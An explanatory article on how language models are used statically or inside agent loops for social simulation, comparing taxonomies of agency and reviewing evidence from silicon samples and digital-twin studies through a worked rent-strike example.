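# Static and agentic uses of language models in social simulation

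## What is the difference between a language model that answers and one that acts as an agent?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then train it further so that its continuations become replies. Social scientists use these models as stand-ins for people in two ways. In static use, a researcher sends the model a question, records the answer and starts afresh with the next question. In agentic use, a program calls the model repeatedly, stores what happened, pursues a stated aim and acts on an environment that responds to its actions.

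Haase and Pokutta (2025) argue in *Beyond Static Responses* that computational social science should move from static to agentic uses of language models. They describe the model in static use as a sophisticated text processor without memory or autonomy, and they place the options between that and a whole artificial society on a six-level scale. Not everyone agrees that the added complexity is worthwhile. Much of the apparent difference between the two kinds of model lies in the program around the model.

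### From prompt to answer

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a prompt, the text given to a model, through OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. Software first converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each point to an entry in the model's vocabulary (typically a word or part of one). The model then assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The software converts the new tokens back into text. Older "n-gram" models worked similarly but took their probabilities from counts of word sequences (Vassar College, *Large Language Models Part 1*, 2025).

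Write x for the prompt and y for the answer, which consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that precedes it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An answer is one draw from this distribution, and a second draw from the same prompt may come out differently.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how tenants respond to a call for a rent strike. She writes a persona, a description of a person for the model to answer as. The persona is Ruth, a 58-year-old school cook who has rented the same flat for nineteen years. Beneath it, the researcher adds that the landlord is raising rents by 15 percent and that some neighbours propose to withhold rent from the first of next month. She then asks whether Ruth would join, yes or no. The persona, the situation and the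 question together make up x.

Suppose the model gives the token "Yes" a score of 2 and "No" a score of 1, with every other token far below. To turn scores into probabilities, the software divides them by a setting called the temperature, T, raises e to each result, and scales the results to add up to one. With T at 1, Ruth answers yes in 73 percent of draws. With T at 0.5 the figure is 88 percent, and with T at 2 it is 62 percent. If the software always takes the top-scoring token instead, Ruth says yes every time. In an example from University of Washington course slides, always taking the most likely token after "The city of Paris is" leads to "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel". So if a hundred calls return 73 yeses, that number describes the model at one temperature, and may or may not also describe real tenants.

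### Why a single call keeps nothing

The call does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. It is therefore stateless, meaning that the output depends only on the current input and on chance. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls language models "memory-less functions" for this reason. If the researcher gets her "yes" and then sends only the word "Why?", the model receives that word without the earlier text about Ruth and the strike.

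A chatbot seems to remember the previous question because the chat program sends the transcript again every time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who use the Claude models, gives a small example. A first request with the text "Hello, Claude" uses 12 input tokens. To ask a follow-up question, the programmer sends the greeting, the reply and the new question together, which uses 30.

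The model need not have written the reply in that transcript. Anthropic allows programmers to write the model's earlier turns themselves, as in the guide's own example. Our researcher could invent a transcript in which Ruth refused to sign a petition last week, and the model would continue from it just as it would from a real transcript with the same words.

Companies now offer to store the transcript on their servers, which saves the programmer some work, but the transcript still has to be part of the model's input. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default and lets a programmer refer back to one by its identifier, though it still bills the earlier tokens as input. Anthropic has a comparable service in beta.

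The context window limits how long a transcript can grow. It is the maximum number of tokens that one call can handle, input and output together. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the limit as a million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others. The same page compares the window to a working memory, separate from the text the model learned from, and warns that accuracy and recall fall as it fills up. A survey question about a rent strike comes nowhere near the limit, but a long simulation can reach it, and then somebody has to decide which parts of the transcript to include in the next call.

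### The agent loop

An agent loop is code that repeats four steps. Let e be the state of the environment, o what the agent observes, m its memory, a its action and t the step number.

1. **Observe.** The code takes from the environment whatever this agent is in a position to see: oₜ = see(eₜ).
2. **Choose.** The code writes a prompt xₜ out of the persona, the aim, the memory mₜ and the observation oₜ. It calls the model and reads an action out of the answer, so that aₜ is a draw from p(· | xₜ).
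3. **Act.** The environment applies the action and moves to a new state: eₜ₊₁ = change(eₜ, aₜ).
4. **Record.** The code updates the stored text: mₜ₊₁ = add(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ).

With many agents, each has its own o, m and a, and the environment changes in response to all their actions. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) defines a simulator in roughly this way for N agents over a fixed number of steps. Its definition also includes a distribution over starting conditions and a reward function for each agent that represents incentives, costs and enforcement.

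Only the second step uses the language model. Ordinary code, which engineers call the harness, does the rest. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) divides simulated people into the same two parts. It also distinguishes the action an agent intends from the action the environment permits. The model may output that Ruth moves into the empty flat upstairs, but the building's rules determine whether she can.

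The loop is easiest to see in software work, where most commercial agents run. Anthropic documents a session that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in a file. The model's first output is a command to run the tests. The harness runs it and adds the result, three failures, to the next input. The second output is a command to read two files, and the harness supplies their contents. The third contains commands to edit the code and rerun the tests, which now pass. The fourth contains only text, so the loop stops. In a social simulation, the commands are social moves, such as speaking to a neighbour, and the loop usually stops when the simulated time runs out.

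### Ten days in Ruth's building

Now the researcher puts Ruth into such a loop, with one pass for each simulated day. The building has 24 flats, the other tenants are also agents, and the landlord follows a few rules the researcher wrote. Ruth's persona is the same as in the single question, but the rest of the input is different and keeps changing.

| Part of the input | Asked once | Day 1 | Day 10 |
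|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Ruth, 58, school cook, nineteen years in the flat | The same | The same |
| Aim | None | Keep the flat and stay on good terms with the neighbours | The same |
| Memory | None | Empty | Entries from nine days, including her talk with Dennis, her call with the landlord and his letter |
| Situation | The rent rise and the strike plan, in the researcher's words | A notice of the rent rise in the letterbox | Fifteen flats have pledged to strike, Dennis has received a threat of eviction, and rent is due today |
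| Request | Yes or no | Choose: talk to someone, write to the landlord, pledge, pay, withhold rent, or wait | The same |

On day 2 Dennis, who lives across the landing, asks Ruth whether she will pledge. On day 4 the landlord telephones, and the model's output has Ruth say that she is undecided. One of the landlord's rules is to offer undecided tenants half the increase, so a letter with that offer appears in her observation on day 5. The letter is added to her memory and is still there when the rent falls due on day 10. If the model had sampled a different answer on day 4, the landlord would not have sent the letter.

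Made-up numbers can illustrate the effect on the result. Suppose that on day 4 the model gives "undecided" a probability of 0.6 and a refusal to talk 0.4, and that on day 10 Ruth withholds her rent with probability 0.35 if she has had the letter and 0.80 if she has not. If nothing else differs between the runs, her probability of joining the strike is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.53, compared with 0.73 from the single question at temperature 1. In general, the probability that an agent does something is an average over its possible histories, each weighted by how likely the system is to produce it.

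The 0.53 estimate depends as much on the landlord's rules as on the language model, and a harsher landlord would have produced a different number. It is therefore not necessarily a better estimate of what real tenants would do. The loop lets Ruth's earlier behaviour, and everyone else's reaction to it, affect her later decision. A single run shows only one way this can happen, so the researcher needs many runs to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

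### The same model in both

Suppose the researcher copies the exact text of Ruth's input on day 10 and sends it as a single question to the same model with the same settings. The possible answers have the same probabilities as they did in the loop, because x is the same. In the loop, however, the system produced the history, partly through Ruth's own actions, whereas in the copied version the researcher supplied it and the answer changes nothing afterwards. "Static" and "agentic" therefore describe systems, and a model is one or the other only because of the code around it.

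Codex, for example, edits files and runs programs on a user's computer, and Bolin notes that it could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Yet it does not use OpenAI's option of referring back to a stored response, mainly to keep every request "fully stateless" and to support customers who want no data kept. Instead, the harness sends the accumulated history with each request. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and the agent continues from there. Anthropic warns that such a replacement can lose specific instructions from early in a session.

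*Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes models as passive, because they give output only in response to a specific input, and agents as having a degree of autonomy. Some of that autonomy comes from the loop, in which the harness keeps supplying inputs without waiting for a person to type them. The model inside need not be an off-the-shelf one. Developers train many recent models specifically to use tools, and the survey mentions robot-control models whose weights change in response to feedback on the robot's actions. Such a system stores experience in the model itself, whereas a harness that only stores text leaves the weights unchanged.

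### Simulated societies before language models

Social simulation is much older than language models. In its classical form, the agent-based model, a researcher creates many artificial individuals, gives each a rule for what to do, and runs the program to see what pattern results for the group. *Eco3S* (2026) lists the three usual components as a set of agents, the relationships among them and the environment they share. For example, a model of a rent strike could have each tenant join once a fixed share of the neighbours has joined, and the researcher would watch whether the strike spreads or dies out. In this tradition, "agent" means only an individual that perceives, decides and acts, and a single line of arithmetic can be enough to make the decision.

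The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is the standard example. Households of two groups occupy squares on a board, and some squares are empty. A household stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours belong to its own group; otherwise it moves to an empty square. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the household leaves and the one it enters, which can prompt other households to move. After enough moves, the households tend to sort into blocks far more uniform than any of them required. Researchers call this emergence, meaning a group pattern that arises from interaction and that nobody wrote into any individual's instructions.

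An LLM social simulation keeps this design and replaces the rule. *SocioVerse2* (2026) builds classical models twice with the same types of observation and action, once with the original rule and once with a chain of prompts to a language model. In Schelling's model, the observation would be who lives next door and the action would be to stay or move. The original rule compares a share of neighbours with a threshold. The new one draws from p(· | xₜ), so it can take account of a persona or something a neighbour said, but nobody can find the reason for a move by reading the rule, as they can with Schelling's.

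Recent simulations let the model do far more than choose between staying and moving. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), fifty agents with fixed personas interact only through three social media platforms. An agent's turn starts when a notification arrives or after 30 minutes without activity. It can then read, reply, post, write to its own memory or stop, and its actions change what the other agents find later. Memory can be much simpler than this. *The Energy Society* (2026) reports from earlier work that a simple log of past actions is enough in some settings.

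### Static use as a choice

When chat assistants were little more than a text box in front of a model, researchers could often use them only statically. By late 2026, the popular assistants have memory and tools. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It saves topics during conversations, and on paid plans it can also search past chats through a tool call. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among ChatGPT's sources, depending on plan and region. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes Gemini's memory setting as on by default too.

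A researcher who wants independent answers now has to arrange for them. This is simple through the companies' APIs, where each request can be sent without reference to earlier ones. The consumer apps require more care. Users can turn off Claude's memory for a single chat, but only before the first message. OpenAI offers a temporary chat with an "Unpersonalized" option, which also can't be changed once the conversation starts. If someone pastes fifty personas one after another into an app with memory on, the first forty-nine may influence the fiftieth answer.

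## Is there a sharp line between static and agentic systems?

An assistant app with its memory switched on is hard to classify. Unlike a static system, it carries information from one answer to the next. But a researcher who pastes in fifty personas has given it no goal, and its answers change nothing outside the chat. Haase and Pokutta accommodate such cases by replacing the two categories with six levels, numbered 0 to 5. A system moves up a level when it gains a capability that systems on the level below lack.

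### The six levels

Haase and Pokutta illustrate their levels with software that handles email.

| Level | Threshold | Phases of Boyd's cycle | What it might do with email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Tool | None (the starting point) | Act | Summarise or classify a message on request |
| 1. Role | Memory | Observe, act | Reply in the manner of an executive assistant |
| 2. Agent-like model | Pursuit of a goal within a task | Observe, orient, act | Learn the user's preferences, flag messages, draft replies |
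| 3. Full agent | Environment, planning and coordination | Observe, orient, decide, act | Watch the inbox, resolve calendar conflicts and follow up unasked |
| 4. Multi-agent system | Coordination among agents | All four, plus learning | Share out an organisation's mail among assistant, press and legal agents |
| 5. Complex adaptive system | Emergence and adaptation | All four, plus learning and emergence | Simulate how work norms develop across an organisation |

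The third column refers to the military strategist John Boyd, who described decision-making as a cycle. People observe their surroundings, orient themselves by interpreting new information in context, decide what to do, and act, and the results feed into the next observation. Boyd's cycle resembles the agent loop, but it splits the choice into two phases and has no separate step for recording.

In Haase and Pokutta's mapping, a tool only acts. A role also observes, in the sense that it reads its input from the perspective of its profile. Planning lets a system orient itself, and using tools and getting feedback from them completes the cycle at Level 3. At Level 4, agents also learn from one another's output, and at Level 5, their opinions and behaviour can change as they interact.

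Higher levels need more software. Level 0 needs only a model and a prompt, Level 2 adds control logic and multi-step prompts, Level 3 adds a persistent memory store and access to tools, and Level 4 adds a way for agents to exchange messages and divide up work. The order of the levels also follows the subject matter of social science, from individual minds through small groups to whole populations. *Building Socially Grounded Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reuses this order in an argument about validity.

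### Do the levels hold up?

Haase and Pokutta are inconsistent about whether memory separates Level 1 from Level 0, the lowest level. In their table of thresholds, they separate the two by memory, and they list "session memory" among the parts a Level 1 system needs. In their longer description, they write that Level 1 systems "remain stateless", and the executive assistant in the email example has no memory beyond the current prompt. If Level 1 systems are stateless, only the persona separates the two levels. The program that asks Ruth about the rent strike would then be a Level 1 system with her description in the prompt and a Level 0 system without it, although the program is the same. Yet some of their Level 1 examples have memory, such as the simulated users of film and book sites that researchers built to test recommendations.

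Haase and Pokutta place similar survey simulations at different levels. A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a model gives when prompted with many personas. They put the 2023 survey simulation by Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Level 2, but "random silicon sampling", which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, at Level 1. Both methods give a model demographic descriptions and collect its answers, and neither depends on the control logic or multi-step prompts that Level 2 is supposed to require. Two other studies, including the study of simulated film and book users, appear at both levels.

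Haase and Pokutta offer these placements as illustrations and call their paper a "living document", so a few odd ones do not refute the scheme. Still, they seem to have sorted the research partly by its purpose. Their Level 2 headings are experiment replication, survey simulation and measurement, and a researcher can do all three with single prompts.

Level 5, the top of Haase and Pokutta's scale, includes systems of very different sizes. They describe it as hundreds or even thousands of interacting agents, and one of their examples, AgentSociety, is a simulator with more than 10,000. Another is Generative Agents, a simulated town that they call small-scale. It has 25 inhabitants, according to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025). Level 5 also includes a counselling system in which several models act as psychologists from different schools and another model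 picks the best response. Yet CollabStory, which also uses several models, chaining them together to write fiction, is at Level 0.

So the number of agents cannot define Level 5. Haase and Pokutta's stated threshold is emergence, which is a different kind of threshold from the others. A programmer can check whether a system has a memory store by reading the code, but has to run the system to see whether it produces emergence, and the same program might produce a group pattern in one run and not in the next. Emergence also does not require the lower levels. In Schelling's model, households with no memory, language or plan sort themselves into blocks.

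The mapping to Boyd's cycle has a similar weakness. Haase and Pokutta add the "decide" phase at Level 3, but they describe the agent-like systems of Level 2 as already choosing among competing options. More fundamentally, it is hard to say which phases a single call leaves out. If the model observes, orients and decides when it receives Ruth's day-10 input in the loop, it also does so when a researcher sends the same text as a single question. The single question lacks the link from the action back to the next observation, and a system does not acquire that link one phase at a time.

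### Features that vary independently

The six levels form a single scale only if each level adds to the features of the one before it. Four features (memory that lasts between calls, an aim, an environment that responds, and more than one agent) can be combined in 2⁴ = 16 ways if each is either present or absent. A scale that adds one feature at a time can include only five of these combinations, from none of the features to all four. This limitation matters if people build systems with any of the other eleven.

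*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that have some features of an agent but lack others. ReAct, a system from 2022, alternates between reasoning about a task and taking an action, such as searching Wikipedia or making a move in a text game. It has an aim and an environment but no long-term memory. SayCan controls a kitchen robot by choosing among 551 fixed skills, such as "go to the table". It acts in the physical world but also has no long-term record of events. Tree of Thoughts searches through possible steps towards solving a puzzle. It has an aim and a fairly elaborate way of deciding, but its only external action is to submit the final answer.

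Voyager, which plays Minecraft, has long-term memory. It writes small programs for tasks such as crafting a stone sword, stores the ones that work and builds later programs out of them. As a single agent, it would rank below the counselling system with its panel of psychologists on Haase and Pokutta's scale, although it learns from its own experience and chooses its next task.

Sumers and colleagues therefore describe agents along three dimensions instead of ranking them. The first is memory, which they divide into working memory for the current decision and long-term memory for past events, facts and procedures. The second is the set of available actions. External actions affect the environment, while internal ones retrieve a memory, reason about it or store something new. The third is the decision procedure, which may propose one action or propose several, evaluate them and select the best.

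Increasing the scale of a simulation can even leave each agent with less to decide. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* describes simulators that connect language models to established platforms for agent-based modelling. These simulators gain scale and a more detailed environment, but they often restrict what the language model can decide.

Some features depend on others, which is the best argument for a scale. Coordination requires at least two agents, and an agent that pursues an aim over ten days needs some record of its progress, though not necessarily in its memory. If Ruth has signed a pledge on the noticeboard downstairs, a version of her with no memory can read her signature there.

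Sumers and colleagues suggest drawing the line between an agent and its environment by asking who controls the thing in question. Wikipedia is part of the environment because other people can change it, but an offline copy that only the agent can write to counts as memory. By this test, Ruth's diary is memory and the noticeboard is part of the environment.

Sumers and colleagues count agents in a similar way. They treat a prompt that proposes actions and a prompt that evaluates them as parts of one agent if the two depend on each other. If each would be useful without the other, it may make more sense to speak of two agents. They also accept that practitioners may choose whichever description suits their work, provided they use it consistently.

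Sumers and colleagues call a program a language agent when it puts the model in a feedback loop with an external environment. A fixed chain of prompts does not qualify, however long it is. This is probably the best candidate for a sharp line, but it depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In a fiction-writing chain such as CollabStory, nothing external responds if the whole chain counts as one system, but if each model counts as an agent, its co-authors are its environment.

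### Other definitions of an agent

The argument about definitions is older than language models. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, quote a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses their field just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. They then distinguish two notions. On the weak one, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

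- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

They too imagined an email assistant, which in one scenario notices that a conference has accepted its user's paper and starts looking into travel options without being asked. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (1998) describes a much simpler email program that displays an icon when a message arrives. The program runs by itself and responds to its surroundings, but the paper does not count it as an agent because it cannot act flexibly.

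These tests apply to a system's behaviour, however it is produced, and do not require lasting memory. Ruth in the loop would pass if she sometimes approached a neighbour first. The single question about the strike fails because the model takes no initiative and receives no information about what its answer led to. Schelling's households also fail, because they do not communicate, so social scientists were using the word "agent" more loosely than computer scientists well before either group had language models.

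On Wooldridge and Jennings's stronger notion, people also describe or build the agent in terms that normally apply to humans, such as belief and intention. The description alone is not enough, because it can fit even a light switch. Yoav Shoham, whom they quote, points out that we can coherently call a switch a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description adds nothing because we already understand switches, but it becomes useful for systems too complicated to predict from their mechanism.

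The survey by Plaat and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in December 2025, defines agentic language models as models that reason, act and interact. Under its fuller definition, they take in natural language from an environment, reason to make decisions, and act autonomously on the environment to achieve specific goals. Lasting memory is again not required, so ReAct qualifies. The idea of reasoning comes from symbolic AI, acting from robotics, and interacting from the study of multi-agent systems. The survey also covers work that involves only one or two of the three.

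The later textbook by van Duijn and colleagues is stricter on one point: it requires agents to observe the effects of their actions and adapt their behavior in response. A simulated tenant who sends the landlord the same complaint every day, whatever the reply, would act and interact but would not meet this condition.

People who build social simulations often care most about interaction. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) covers only collective behaviour that arises when agents interact. It excludes both simulations of individual users who never meet and teams of agents built to complete a task. Haase and Pokutta place such teams at Level 4 of their scale, above any single simulated person. *SimSpark* (2025) similarly separates goal-oriented agents from simulation-oriented ones, which are meant to mimic something in the real world. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient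 for Social Simulation* treats the individual and the collective as separate axes. Work on the first tries to make each agent a stable and plausible stand-in for a person, while work on the second concerns how agents are connected and how the whole system behaves.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers the most finely graded alternative. It compares seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024 and identifies four dimensions, each with a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity is how far a system can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

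They then scored four systems, of which the two language models are now well out of date.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on every other dimension. Waymo's car is more autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less general. Ranking all four systems therefore requires deciding how much each dimension counts. Even ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, scores above zero on every dimension, partly because its answers can influence what people do.

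Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed these scales for regulators, so they are less suited to social simulation. Efficacy depends partly on how consequential the environment is, so an agent in a simulated world can score at most 3. An agent that could rearrange everything in Ruth's simulated building would get the same score as a robot with a minor effect on a real one. That is sensible for judging danger, but a social scientist would want to know whether Ruth's actions change what the other tenants face. None of the four scales measures that, and none covers memory or the number of agents.

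Researchers use the word "autonomy" in two senses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mean independence from a supervisor. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which collects attributes of agentic AI from 21 scholarly works, cites an older idea from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. Ruth can run for ten days without anyone intervening, so she is highly autonomous in the first sense, but she has little autonomy in the second if her persona includes the sentence "you always side with your neighbours".

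### Five systems compared

For social simulation, stating each feature separately is more informative than giving a system a level. The table does this for five systems. "Memory" here means a store that the system itself can add to and that lasts beyond the current task.

| System | Memory | Aim | Environment that responds | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues' survey simulation | None | None beyond answering as the persona | None | Many personas, no contact |
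| CollabStory | None | Write a story together | None, unless the co-authors count | Several |
| ReAct | None | Complete the task it is given | Wikipedia, text games, websites | One |
| Voyager | Programs it has written | Sets its own next task | Minecraft | One |
| Generative Agents | Past events and conclusions drawn from them | Follow a daily plan, which can change | A simulated town and its other residents | 25 |

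## What can single answers tell social scientists, and where do they fall short?

Surveys suit static use because respondents usually answer alone, and one respondent's answers don't change the next one's questions. A researcher can therefore simulate a survey without giving the model memory, a goal or an environment. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, called the resulting set of simulated respondents a silicon sample. Researchers in psychology, economics, sociology and marketing have since used the method, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

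### Making a silicon sample

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the personas. Argyle and colleagues took the respondents of real surveys, so that the silicon sample had the same mix of ages, parties and so on.
2. Write a prompt for each persona. Theirs were short first-person backstories, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", followed by a question or an unfinished sentence.
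3. Collect the answers, either by letting the model generate one or by recording the probability it assigns to each option.
4. Compare the distribution of answers with that of the human respondents.

The first step corrects for a skew in the training data, since people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any country. Let B be a background and V an answer. The share of a population that gives the answer V is

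P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The model estimates P(V | B), the probability that someone with background B gives answer V. The survey provides P(B), the share of people with that background. Suppose the model predicts that 73 percent of tenants over 55 would join a rent strike, but only 40 percent of younger tenants would. If 30 percent of a city's tenants are over 55, the silicon sample gives 0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.50. If only 10 percent of the people who wrote the training text were over 55, weighting by their age mix would give 0.43. Using the survey's weights corrects the mix of people but not any error in the model's estimates of 73 and 40 percent.

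For the last step, researchers often use the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If 50 percent of the simulated tenants say yes and 44 percent of the real ones do, the distance is 0.06, so 6 percent of the simulated answers would have to change for the two distributions to match.

Researchers usually ask one question at a time and reset the model after each prompt, a procedure that *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) calls slow silicon sampling. In the fast version, they request many answers in one long prompt. Resetting keeps earlier questions from affecting later answers, but it also means that a simulated respondent can give contradictory answers.

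### Early successes

Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to create a silicon respondent for each participant in the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey. They gave the model up to ten facts about the participant, such as race, age, party and church attendance, and had it complete a sentence like "In 2016, I voted for". The simulated Republican share of the vote was 39.1 percent for 2012, compared with 40.4 percent among the human respondents. For 2016 it was 43.2 percent, compared with 47.7, and for 2020, which came after the model's training text ended, it was 47.2 percent, compared with 41.2.

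The simulated vote matched the real person's in 85 to 89 percent of cases. Much of this success probably came from the party named in the backstory. Agreement was 97 percent for strong partisans, whose votes are easy to guess, but only 53 percent for independents in 2020, little better than chance.

Their other two tests relied less on party. In one, GPT-3 listed four words that describe Republicans or Democrats, as human respondents had done in an earlier survey. Evaluators thought a human had written 61.2 percent of the model's lists and 61.7 percent of the human ones. In the other, the model received eleven of a respondent's survey answers and predicted the twelfth. Questions that were strongly related in the human data were usually strongly related in the simulated data too. Argyle and colleagues suggested using silicon samples to try out wordings and hypotheses before paying for human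 respondents. The word-list study cost them $29 in GPT-3 fees.

Economists soon took up the idea. In a 2023 working paper, John Horton proposed using language models as simulated economic agents, which he called "homo silicus". He gave them endowments, information and preferences, placed them in situations from well-known experiments, and got results qualitatively similar to the originals.

The 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 could predict treatment effects, a harder task than predicting opinions. It used 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. For each experiment, GPT-4 answered in the role of many different Americans, some shown the treatment text and others the control text. The difference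 between the two groups' answers was the predicted effect. These predictions correlated with the real effects at r = 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

The final version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies not published or posted before the model's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. In a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled experts.

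However, the model systematically overestimated the size of effects. A correlation does not detect this, because it would be perfect even if every simulated effect were five times too large. A researcher could therefore trust such a simulation to pick the more promising of two messages, but not to decide how many people to recruit, because overestimated effects lead to samples that are too small.

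Models also have more trouble with interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication by Cui and colleagues of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions.

### Simulating a particular person

A digital twin is supposed to match the individual behind it, which Argyle and colleagues did not expect of a silicon respondent. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans, starting with a two-hour spoken interview of each. An AI interviewer followed a script written by sociologists, beginning with the person's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke 6,491 words on average.

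The participants then took a personality test and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. This second round is the most useful part of the design because it shows how often the participants' answers changed, which limits how well anyone could hope to predict them.

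In the original analysis, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the twins matched their participants' GSS answers in 68.85 percent of cases. The participants repeated their own answers in 81.25 percent of cases when asked again. The often-quoted 85 percent is the first figure divided by the second, not the share of answers the twins got right. On the same relative scale, twins built only from age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 percent, and twins built from a paragraph the participants had written about themselves scored 70 percent.

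Park and colleagues call these simulated people generative agents, but they are mostly static systems. Each prompt includes the full, unchanging transcript, which works as a very long persona. For experiments with several steps, the original version added short notes on what the agent had already seen and answered. Otherwise, nothing an agent did affected the questions it received later.

In November 2026, Park and colleagues published a revision. They reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, removed 27 GSS questions that resembled something in the interview, and added twins built from the participants' answers to other survey questions. Interviews alone gave 69.4 percent accuracy on the GSS. Survey answers alone did about equally well, and combining the two raised accuracy by about three points.

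| What the prompt contained | Personality traits: correlation with the person's own | Economic games: average error on a 0–1 scale | Experiments: median overestimate of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.73 | 0.27 | 8.2 times |
| A self-written paragraph | 0.75 | 0.27 | 5.8 times |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 0.29 | 5.5 times |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.28 | 5.2 times |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 0.29 | 4.9 times |
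| The same people two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.21 | – |

More information about a person improved the personality scores and reduced the exaggeration of effects, though the best twins still made effects almost five times too large. The added information did not improve predictions of choices in the games. Guessing the average choice for everybody would have had an error of 0.28, as good as any of the twins built from interviews or surveys.

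A shorter interview might be enough. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, GSS accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The transcripts contain an explicit answer to about one GSS question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work.

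### A harder test of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got far less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used an existing panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, and invited them to 19 new studies on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They then gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of each person's earlier answers and had it take the same new studies on that person's behalf. They compared the model's answers with the participants' for 1,784 people and 164 outcomes.

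Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with the distance expressed as a share of the scale's range. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the accuracy was 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and a persona of 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. Nearly 500 further answers per person therefore improved accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

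The extra data did help to rank people, but the correlation between a twin's answer and the human's was still weak. It averaged 0.20 across participants, compared with 0.145 for demographic personas. The twins' average answers were also off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of ten people would have roughly the same expected error.

These results conflict less with Park and colleagues' than they seem to. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people, separately for each question. Park and colleagues originally correlated them across questions, separately for each person, which can give a high figure even if the model only predicts which statements most people agree with. The studies also differed in how closely the new questions resembled the old ones. Park and colleagues mostly predicted survey attitudes from other attitudes and life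 stories, whereas Peng and colleagues included many newly designed tasks.

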